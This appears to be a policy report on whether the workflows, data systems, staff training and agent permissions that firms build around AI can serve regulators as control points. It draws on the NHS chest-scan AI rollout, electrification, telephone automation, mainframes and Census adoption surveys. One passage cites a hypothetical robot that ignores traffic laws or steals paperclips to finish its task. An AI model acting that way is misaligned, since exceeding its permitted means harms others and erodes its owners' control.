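# Workflow redesign, data systems and staff training as control points for AI deployment

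## What firms must build around a new technology, and why regulators care

A general purpose technology is one that most of an economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) looks like another. Firms rarely gain much from such a technology just by buying it. They also have to reorganize work around it, build the systems it depends on and train their staff to use it. Economists call this spending complementary investment. With AI, these investments also interest regulators and safety teams. If a hospital or an insurer cannot make serious use of AI until it has made them, regulators and safety teams might be able to set conditions on the AI at that stage, and might have months to prepare while the work is done.

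In July 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million fund to bring AI tools for reading chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of its 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The planners expected contracts by November 2023 and tools in clinical use from December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. In the three regional networks they studied most closely, hospitals signed contracts in March, May and September 2024, and the tools went live between July 2024 and January 2025. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts had a tool in clinical use. For a good part of that time, a hospital could own a working AI system but be unable to use it on patients' scans.

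Much of the trusts' work in the meantime was complementary investment. They redesigned the workflow so that radiologists had to finish reading a scan before looking at the AI's reading. One network also sorted its scans into "critical", "high" and "standard" so that staff would report the critical ones first. The trusts also had to connect the tool to their data systems, meaning the software that schedules radiology work and the archive that stores the images. These systems differed between trusts, so the technical teams often had to repeat the work at each one. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts onto a common archive, which delayed this tool but should help with the next one.

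Suppliers then trained a few "super users", who were to teach their colleagues. At one site, the safety assessment found that the hospital did not set access to its diagnostic system person by person, so it had no ready way to ensure that only trained staff used the AI. It settled on a formal training log, which staff recognised would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and they change. Finally, the trusts had to monitor results, using figures on the service from before the AI arrived and every six months afterwards.

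AI agents require a fifth investment beyond these four. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task, with little step-by-step instruction. The chest-scan tools only displayed a reading for a clinician to consider. An agent that settles insurance claims has to open the policy, change the claim record and order a payment, so somebody at the insurer has to decide which of those actions to permit.

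The idea that a technology needs things built around it is older than AI. The usual definition of a general purpose technology goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995). The third part of that definition, further inventions in the industries that use the technology, involves complementary investment. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* built a growth model on this idea. In the model, each new generation of the technology prompts investment in compatible inputs, and it affects the economy only after enough of them exist. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. The term "complements" was later extended to cover a firm's own reorganisation. The difference matters because suppliers sell inputs, which regulators can sometimes inspect, while reorganisation happens inside one firm.

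### Leverage and time

Regulators hope to gain two things from these investments, leverage and time. Leverage is the power to change how AI is deployed by setting conditions at a control point, a step in deployment where an identifiable party can see what is happening and can allow it, refuse it or set conditions. Gaining time requires only a delay between the technology becoming available and firms using it deeply.

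Leverage and delay can exist separately, and the NHS programme has an example of each. The programme would not release its money until it had baseline data on the services the AI was going to change. This condition gave it leverage that did not depend on delay, since even a trust with tidy records that could supply the data quickly would have had to meet it. In practice, seven of the ten networks in the study struggled to produce the data quickly, because some measures meant linking records from several sources. Integration with the imaging systems slowed deployment, but local IT staff, clinical leads and the supplier's engineers did the work, so an outside regulator gained some time but no say over what they did.

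Whether a regulator has time or leverage makes a practical difference. Time runs out once the engineers finish, and it is useful only if somebody uses it to write rules, test systems or train inspectors. Leverage can outlast the delay, though it may be strongest at one moment. As Ramsay and colleagues describe the programme, the hold on the money was tied to the baseline figures, and the six-monthly reports came later.

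Delay is also easy to create deliberately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They also describe people who are good at finding the bottlenecks that limit AI's effects, such as professional norms and organisational inertia, and who use them to keep things as they are. Their examples are the resistance to self-driving cars and the bans on AI legal advice. Somebody who holds a control point can use it to make a deployment safer or just to stop it, and outsiders may struggle at first to tell which.

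### The claim that deployment gives leverage

The best-known defence of intervening when AI is deployed is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is transformative but that people can and should keep it under control. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to adopt the products, and then use spreads as firms, norms and laws change to fit. They argue that each stage has its own limit on speed, and they expect the last, diffusion, to take decades.

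In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks come when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that this leaves individuals, organisations and policymakers "many points of leverage for shaping those impacts". They conclude that the speed of capability development matters less than most people in the debate think, and that effort should go to the deployment stage.

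The argument depends mainly on two claims. The first is that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A more capable claims agent still cannot pay a claim if the insurer has not given it access to the payment system. The second is that organisations hand over important decisions gradually, and only to systems that have done well on less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

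The essay also proposes ordinary controls, including audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", the security principle of giving each actor only the access its task requires. Any deployer that wants to run agents has to invest in permissions and monitoring anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of having a human approve every action, which is the control most people think of first. They expect that person to end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the arrangement to lose out to a less safe competitor.

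The step about gradual trust is a claim about how organisations behave, and an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes it look less secure than the paperclip story does. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its developers validated it internally. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data gave away the answer. In hospitals the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why safety-critical fields take up complex models slowly. Hospitals still adopted this tool, though, and checks before deployment stop a bad system only if someone runs a test that the system would fail.

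In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A developer, the company that trains and supplies a model, can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, while changes to how those people work take far longer. In this sense of deployment, the leverage belongs mostly to the developer and whoever regulates it, and much of it is gone after launch day. The workflows, data systems and training that a hospital or an insurer builds are part of diffusion. Calling them control points is therefore a narrower claim than calling deployment one, and harder to establish. It means that an identifiable party can see and refuse some of the steps in diffusion.

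Narayanan and Kapoor have since set some limits on their argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they point out that their argument from slow diffusion concerns the labour market, and that an attacker can do harm without going through organisational adoption. Against misuse they rely on resilience, which means strengthening the hospitals, power grids and laboratories that attackers would target. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of improving AI. The original essay concedes that safety regulation would be harder if firms adopted AI so fast that regulators could only act too late, which Narayanan and Kapoor had not seen happen in consequential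 tasks as of early 2025.

### Four properties of a control point

A rival approach puts the control point much earlier, at the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expect rules on deployment to form part of any regime for the most advanced AI, but they do not think such rules can deal with the worst risks alone. A single copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, so nobody can reliably find every deployment, especially when the model's files are public or stolen. Some harms can also spread far from where the model runs. A design for a new pathogen can be sent anywhere, and it could come from a model that its developer uses only internally.

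Their alternative is to watch an input to AI, and they judge each candidate input by four properties.

- Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that the thing is there. Large AI computing clusters contain tens of thousands of chips, fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households.
- Excludability is whether somebody can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. An algorithm, once published, is available to everyone. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
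- Quantifiability is whether a rule can attach to a number. Inspectors can count chips, and chips have measurable speed and memory.
- Supply chain concentration is whether only a few parties provide it. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only one other company, ASML, produces.

Without the first property, a regulator cannot see a violation, and without the second, it has nothing it can withhold. The third lets it set a limit that both sides can check. The fourth means it has fewer parties to deal with. Sastry and colleagues rated the main inputs to AI and the resulting trained model as follows.

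| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgement of people who were arguing for the governance of computing power. They rate its detectability "High" but acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it; the owner would have to monitor and report that. A deployer deals with the last column. Few companies supply leading models, but a model in use is hard to find and measure, which is a reason to look at what firms build around it.

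Four questions need answers before anyone can treat workflow redesign, data systems, training, agent permissions or monitoring as a control point. The fourth, how few parties are involved, is uncomfortable because researchers disagree about whether concentration helps. Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI out of most hands, because its reliance on a single chokepoint makes it brittle. They call American export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but they doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation, since publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They add that one breakthrough in cheap training could be enough to upset a defence that rests mainly on nonproliferation, and they would rather spread defences across society. Sastry and colleagues,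 by contrast, hold that governing is easier when fewer parties are involved. In the NHS programme, supply was concentrated but governance was dispersed. Sixteen AI suppliers bid for contracts in the ten networks studied, and the networks chose only two. The trusts that had to make the tools work each had their own governance procedure, with its own forms and meeting schedule.

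## Estimating the delay from electricity, telephone exchanges and computers

The NHS hospitals began using their chest-scan tools seven to thirteen months later than planned. Economists cite delays of decades for earlier general purpose technologies. A regulator who counts on that much time should know how economists estimated these delays and what firms were doing during them. AI may be similarly delayed if the firms were mostly redesigning work, but the history is a much weaker guide if they were waiting for cheap power or for an old steam engine to wear out.

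### From steam shafts to a motor on each machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, most American factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the time to reconstruct what replaced it. The engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts brought the power down to the machines. Machines therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

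Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, both through the old system of shafts. Owners had reason to make such a limited change, because they already knew the faults of their shafts and belts and had to replace only the power source. Printers and textile makers, who needed clean and steady power, were among the first to switch.

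In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft that drove one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could stop one shop while the rest ran, and could put machines that did related jobs together. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that could hardly have been powered by belts from a central shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving mattered much less than the freedom to rearrange the work.

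Unit drive went further, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and extend a building without rehanging shafts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect unit drive with single-storey factories, where materials moved through in a line and the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those pleased with the results were presumably the most likely to report them.

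Some engineers were arguing for unit drive, a separate motor on every tool, by 1895, but it became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody surveyed which drive system factories used, so Devine dates the change from indirect evidence. Engineers were still debating group drive against unit drive in 1926, and toolmakers were still moving towards machines with a built-in motor in 1928. Factories generated most of the electricity for their own motors until purchased power overtook it some time between 1909 and 1919.

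The productivity gains came late too. David and Wright calculate that American manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

### Turning the shares into a delay

A common way to quantify a history like this is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The factory data come from *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982), which lists the horsepower of the engines and motors that drove machinery. The shares and growth rates below are calculated from that list.

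| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | All power for machinery (thousand horsepower) | Electric share | Logistic growth rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | 5,848 | 0.3% | |
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | 4.8% | 0.292 |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 24.7% | 0.187 |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53.1% | 0.124 |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78.4% | 0.117 |
| 1939 | 44,827 | 52,055 | 86.1% | 0.053 |

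The method works on odds, meaning the electric share divided by the share that is not electric. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each year. That amount is the growth rate, *r*:

*r* = [ln(odds at the end) − ln(odds at the start)] ÷ number of years

Economists often measure the length of a transition as the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%. Over that range the odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the transition takes 4.39 ÷ *r* years.

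In 1899 factories had 475,000 horsepower of electric motors and 9,378,000 of other power, which gives odds of 0.051 and a logarithm of −2.98. In 1919 they had 15,612,000 and 13,782,000, which gives odds of 1.13 and a logarithm of 0.12. The logarithm rose by 3.11 in 20 years, so *r* was 0.155 a year, and the motors' share should have taken about 28 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from 1904 to 1932.

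It took longer, and the electric share was still only 86% in 1939, more than 35 years after it had passed 10%. The growth rate in the last column of the table fell in every decade, whereas it would have stayed constant under a logistic curve. An analyst in 1909 using the figures for 1899 and 1909 would have predicted a share of 68% by 1919, but the actual share was 53%. That error would have left a regulator with more time than expected, but one case is not enough to know whether the error would go the same way again.

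The estimate also depends on the data source. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts electricity's share at 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of 0.119 per year and takes 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%, nine years longer than a curve through Devine's figures for 1899 and 1919.

A bigger problem is that the share measures motor capacity rather than changes in how factories worked. The motors in the basement of the Connecticut mill counted like any others, although the mill had changed almost nothing about its work. Unit drive also inflated the share. A motor that drove a group of machines could be sized for their average load, but a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. A factory that had already electrified could therefore multiply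 its electric horsepower by switching from group to unit drive, without doing any more work.

The horsepower figures are therefore a poor guide to depth of use, or how far a technology has entered a firm's work. Electricity supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, but factories were mostly redesigned in the 1920s. A regulator who wanted to influence how factories reorganised would still have had time in 1919, even though the change looked half over judging by the share of power.

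### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Telephone companies originally needed an operator to connect, or switch, each call by hand. Mechanical switching dates from March 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It finished replacing its local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

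Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied AT&T in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* because the usual reasons for slow adoption do not fit it. The company was enormous and had plenty of capital, and its managers were already testing automatic switching in the 1900s. It made its own equipment, so no supplier could demand unreasonable terms. It also had a strong reason to automate. With 1,000 subscribers there are about half a million possible connections, and with 100,000 about 5 billion, so switchboard work became far more complex as cities grew. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators were more than half of its workforce.

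Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early part of the delay to how many other activities depended on the operator. They call such a task "integral", meaning that in the extreme case it interacts with every other task in the firm. AT&T had built its services, prices, billing, accounting and equipment around human operators, so replacing only the operator with a machine would have left the rest of the business incompatible with it. AT&T adapted the switching equipment and the business to each other, and began automating only once the two fitted together.

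Shops met the same problem on a smaller scale when they began to use barcode scanners in the 1970s. Scanners alone could save some labour at the till, but to get the full benefit shops also needed computer systems, stock-control software, suppliers who printed the codes on their packaging, and staff who knew how to use it all.

This explanation fits the wait before 1919 much better than the six decades afterwards, when AT&T already knew what it had to change. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the company put mechanical switching into more than half of the national network between 1920 and 1940. The rest took nearly 40 more years because automating it would have saved little money. Mechanical switching avoided costs that rose steeply as an exchange grew, so AT&T had little to save at a small rural exchange until the equipment improved or the town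 got bigger. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed the work, but they were too short to explain such a long delay.

The "ninety years" that people quote about AT&T is therefore a poor figure for planning. A regulator who waited until the end of the process would have been writing rules for islands and villages, because most of the operators' work in large cities had changed decades before. AT&T had to work out how to run its business without operators mainly in the 30 years before the first dial telephones and the first few years after them. An outsider might have influenced the answer during that period, though AT&T spent some of it improving the machinery.

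Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation probably encouraged AT&T to adopt new switching equipment, because it could use the investment to justify higher telephone rates. They also think that its size as a monopoly should have made adoption easier. Regulators did set its rates to limit its return on capital, which can leave a firm with little reason to cut costs. If Feigenbaum and Gross are right, the organisational and economic explanations for AT&T's slowness remain plausible, but the evidence comes from one company with an unusual relationship to its regulator.

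### Computer users who kept their mainframes

In the 1980s large organisations ran their payroll, bank machines or reservations on mainframes, central computers that staff used through desk terminals. Client/server computing was meant to replace mainframes. Personal computers would handle the parts of a job that people saw, and smaller networked machines called servers would hold the data and process transactions. Prototypes existed by the late 1980s, and technologists expected the change to be reasonably quick.

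In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) used surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computing sites in the United States to track when each site first tried client/server systems, when it moved its work over, and when it removed its last mainframe. Mainframe sellers quickly lost sales and market value, but corporate data centres at first kept adding mainframe capacity, more slowly than before, while also buying servers.

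Bresnahan and Greenstein found evidence that the switch was slow because of the cost of co-invention, their term for the experimenting that users must do before a technology becomes useful to them. Co-invention is close to complementary investment, but the term emphasises that users have to work out what to build as well as pay for it. The way the sites behaved did not support the popular theories that vendors had locked their customers in, that computer departments were blocking a change that threatened their jobs, or that buyers were either too sceptical or too optimistic about the new systems.

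Co-invention cost most at sites with complex or unusual applications. No two large systems were exactly alike, so a software vendor could not sell one ready-made replacement for them all. Hardware had typically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a central computing facility's budget, so cheaper hardware did little to reduce the other costs. Smaller changes could also be slow. In a 1996 Stanford News article, Bresnahan described a department at the oil company Texaco where the person who paid the electric bills bought a personal computer and built a database for the job. People making changes like this often told interviewers that they could not see how to do all that the trade press promised, so they did something that might lead in that direction and hoped that a colleague or customer would improve on it.

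Immature technology also contributed to the delay. In an earlier paper, Bresnahan and Greenstein describe many buyers who chose to wait for client/server systems to mature. Waiting and co-invention are hard to separate, because cautious buyers are partly waiting for the results of other buyers' experiments. The surveys in the 1996 study end in 1994, while the change was still under way. They are good evidence of why large users moved slowly, but provide little evidence of how long the whole transition took.

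The same computers spread at very different speeds in different settings. Smaller machines sharply reduced the mainframe's share of the American computer market from 1970 to the mid-1980s, but mainframes kept their place in the central facilities of large organisations throughout the 1980s. A national adoption figure would have made the shift to personal computers look complete when they had barely affected the systems that ran payrolls and bank accounts.

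### Investment that the statistics do not count

While firms are doing this work, a new technology can look useless in the national accounts. Chad Syverson explains why in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. If a company pays for a new office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays people to redesign the company around AI, they count only the wages, as a cost, although the redesign is also an asset that will help the company produce more later. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity at first. Once the redesign starts to raise output, statisticians count the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it, so measured productivity growth overstates true growth.

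Syverson and two co-authors named this dip and overshoot the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, begin from the standard measure of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. Its growth is whatever growth in output is left after subtracting the contributions of more labour and more capital. To correct this figure for investment that nobody has counted, they use a formula that can be written as

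*G* = (1 − *s*) × *m* + *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *G* is true productivity growth and *m* is measured growth. The uncounted investment is a share *s* of true output and grows at rate *i*, while the capital stock grows at rate *k*. The formula subtracts *k* because statisticians usually calculate capital's share of income as whatever labour does not receive, and the uncounted investment distorts that share. The formula also assumes that the stock of uncounted assets grows as fast as the ordinary capital stock.

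Suppose that 5% of true output is uncounted investment in both of two periods, and that capital grows at 3% a year throughout. In the early period, firms are rushing to retrain staff and redesign work, so uncounted investment grows by 20% a year and measured productivity by only 1%. True productivity growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (20% − 3%), or 1.8%. Some years later, after the rush, uncounted investment and measured productivity each grow by 2% a year, so true productivity growth is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × (2% − 3%), or 1.85%. Measured productivity growth doubles between the two periods even though true productivity growth barely changes.

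Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to the United States and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure once they allowed for assets connected with computer hardware and software. Their 2018 working paper of the same title gives 11.3% for the end of 2004 and attributes most of the gap to software, with a correction of about 12% at the start of 2017. Hardware adds about 3%. Research and development makes little difference because firms had been investing in it steadily for decades, so the early and late errors nearly cancelled out.

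The size of these corrections depends heavily on an assumed multiplier of 10, meaning that each dollar of computers or software comes with another nine dollars of assets that don't appear on balance sheets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the firm-level data to measure the multiplier, so they based it on 2002 work by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, who found that a dollar of computer capital went with about 12 dollars of a firm's stock-market value. The standard error was 4 dollars, giving a range of roughly 4 to 20 dollars. The correction is smaller with multipliers of 5, 3 or 2. For research and development, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues could estimate the multiplier directly, it was around 2.

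Well-run companies may also buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, in which case some of the extra value behind the 12 dollars has nothing to do with reorganising around computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat such figures as descriptions of how the market prices firms and do not claim that uncounted assets cause the higher prices. It is safer to conclude that the spending that accompanies a computer has often been several times the spending on the computer itself. A figure like nine dollars is a poor basis for estimating what a particular hospital or insurer must spend on AI.

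The length of a J-curve reflects how long investment keeps rising more than how long a regulator has before any one deployment goes live. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the software curve began in the 1990s and was still in its accumulation phase in 2017, and Syverson's paper puts the period of understated productivity growth in such cases at well beyond a decade. The curve describes a whole economy, and it stays in its early phase as long as firms increase their uncounted investment faster than their other capital. Because software spending kept growing, the national curve could run for twenty years even if each firm finished each project in two.

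Current productivity figures also don't show how far AI has got. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Syverson notes that this acceleration began when AI investment was still small compared with the economy, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone, though it may be contributing now. Industries that use more AI have tended to speed up more, but the relationship is weak enough that chance could explain it. Retail uses little AI and accelerated a great deal, which weakens the pattern considerably. Syverson thinks it is too early to place AI on the curve with much precision.

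### How much of the delay was reorganisation

None of these studies separates the years spent reorganising from the rest of the delay. For electricity, though, David and Wright make clear that much of the delay had other causes. They attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to existing steam-driven factories, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace early. Electrification also gathered momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities cut their rates substantially in real terms. Rates fell partly for political reasons, since utilities had largely escaped control by town governments and could build large networks. Devine adds that toolmakers had to redesign their machines before motors could be built into them.

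New factories help to separate these causes. A firm building from scratch had no old steam plant to protect, and utilities found such firms much easier to sell to than firms that already generated their own power. The Keating Wheel Company had a factory designed around group drive in 1897, only about five years after General Electric described its own system at Schenectady. One keen adopter is weak evidence, but it suggests that working out a new layout took years rather than decades, and that the longer delay came mostly from waiting for old buildings to be replaced and power to get cheaper. Suppliers could also shorten the work. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

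The delay ended fairly abruptly in the 1920s. Owners could easily finance new plants and had a strong reason to save labour in them, because hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. David and Wright connect the higher wages with the end of mass immigration from Europe. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Electricity was only part of the reason, since assembly lines and a more settled workforce also helped. But the evidence for its effect does not rest on national averages alone. Using records of individual plants in North Carolina, Damron finds that factories that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. This history matters to regulators because it shows that a delay can last for decades and then end in most industries at about the same time,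 for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as wages and interest rates.

AI shares some of these causes of delay and lacks others. An insurer that rents an AI model has no steam engine to write off and does not have to wait for a power company to reach its street. It may well have an old claims system that nobody wants to replace, which puts it closer to the mainframe users than to the factory owners. The mainframe study also most directly supports a delay from reorganisation, because Bresnahan and Greenstein tested rival explanations. The older cases offer no precedent for AI's ability to write some of the software that connects it to a firm's records. If that continues, the technical part of the investment should shrink faster than the part that requires people to agree on who does what.

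The choice of cases probably exaggerates the delay as well. Economists study electricity, telephone switching and computers partly because their slow adoption is puzzling, and technologies that spread quickly attract less study. Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn wherever it suited local conditions, because it did not require them to farm very differently. They also note that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change to how doctors worked. Even a general purpose technology can have uses that require little change. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb between "point solutions", which fit into an existing task, and "system solutions", which need a new system around them.

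For someone planning a rule, the amount of existing work that an AI system changes is a more useful guide than any average of the historical delays. A bank can add an AI fraud check to its card payments and leave most of its other work alone. An insurer that uses an AI agent to settle claims has to change its records, its payment system and the jobs of the staff who used to settle claims. Thirty years is probably the wrong estimate for both, but the insurer's regulator is much more likely than the bank's to have time to act before the system is in use.

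## Reading the figures on AI use in firms today

A regulator judging how much time is left would want to know how many firms have already changed their work around AI. Most published figures cover only whether a firm uses AI at all, and even these vary widely. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25% of American businesses were using AI at the start of November 2026. Data from a payments company show that more than half of businesses were paying for it a few weeks earlier. In a survey of executives in four countries, 69% of firms were using it by the turn of the year. These figures can all be right, because the researchers studied different firms, weighted the data differently and counted different things as use.

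### How the Census Bureau counts

The best record of how many American businesses use AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes an annual sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, excluding farms, railways and public administration, among others. The Bureau divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questionnaire every twelve weeks. Two of the questions are about AI: whether the business used it in the last two weeks, and whether it expects to in the next six months. The Bureau has twice added a longer AI supplement, from December 2023 to February 2024 and from November 2025 to February 2026.

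Businesses do not have to answer, and most don't. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16% for the first supplement, or some 164,500 businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 10% for the second, or about 117,000 responses. The Bureau weights the answers so that the respondents match the full sample by state, industry and size. Weighting cannot correct the figures if, among businesses of the same state, industry and size, those that use AI are more likely to respond. The top size class covers every business with 20 or more employees, so a business with 30 staff can stand in for one with 3,000 that did not reply.

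The published standard errors measure only how much an estimate would vary between samples. In the first supplement, 5.0% of businesses said that they used AI, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. That is very precise, but it doesn't account for any difference between firms that reply and firms that don't.

One person also answers for the whole business. When the Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in accounts and did not know what the technical staff were doing. Respondents can choose "do not know", and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 10 to 11% did so in late 2025. The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. Leaving them out would raise a rate of 18% to about 20%.

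### Two changes of wording

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that a software company would struggle to answer this question, and that the wording leaves out finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. Measured use rose from about 10% to about 18%, too large an increase to be explained by new adoption that month alone.

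The two series cannot easily be joined, because a government shutdown stopped collection for the six weeks before the change and the Bureau never ran both questions side by side. Scaling up the old figures does not work either, because the increase varied so much by industry. Allen calculates that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might well have used AI in its office but not on the factory floor.

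The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following a presidential executive order, began asking whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces both versions of the question. The old version gave technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, while the new one lists tasks such as writing marketing material, coding and answering customers. A manager who did not recognise the old terms might recognise the new ones, or might hesitate to say the business uses superintelligence.

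The effect of the name change looks small so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census figures, gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two with the new one. The rate fell further, from 18.9% to 17.5%, between two surveys early in 2026 with no change to the question. Health care dropped three points when the name changed, but it had also dropped three points between those two earlier surveys. With only two surveys since the change, it is safest to treat November 2025 to early October 2026 as one series and start a new one after it.

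Even within a single series, small movements can mislead. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management that seemed to show AI use at companies with 250 or more employees peaking at around 14% and slipping to 12%. The following year, under the broader question, the rate for companies of that size rose from around 30% in February to around 40% in October.

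### Counting firms and counting workers

The latest rates by firm size appear below, next to Allen's figures for the share of American firms and jobs in each size class. Willison averaged the rates over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Businesses using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 21–24% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
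| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

AI use is 23.3% among the smallest businesses, those with one to four employees, slightly higher than among those with five to nineteen. Small firms caught up late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports no significant change among businesses with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, and under 20% use among the very smallest.

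The national rate of AI use is firm-weighted, which means it counts every firm equally. Because almost all firms are small, it is close to the rate for small firms. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of workers. Suppose that nine shops have 10 employees each and do not use AI, while a bank with 910 employees does. The firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%. In the second Census supplement, the firm-weighted rate was 18% and the employment-weighted rate was 32%.

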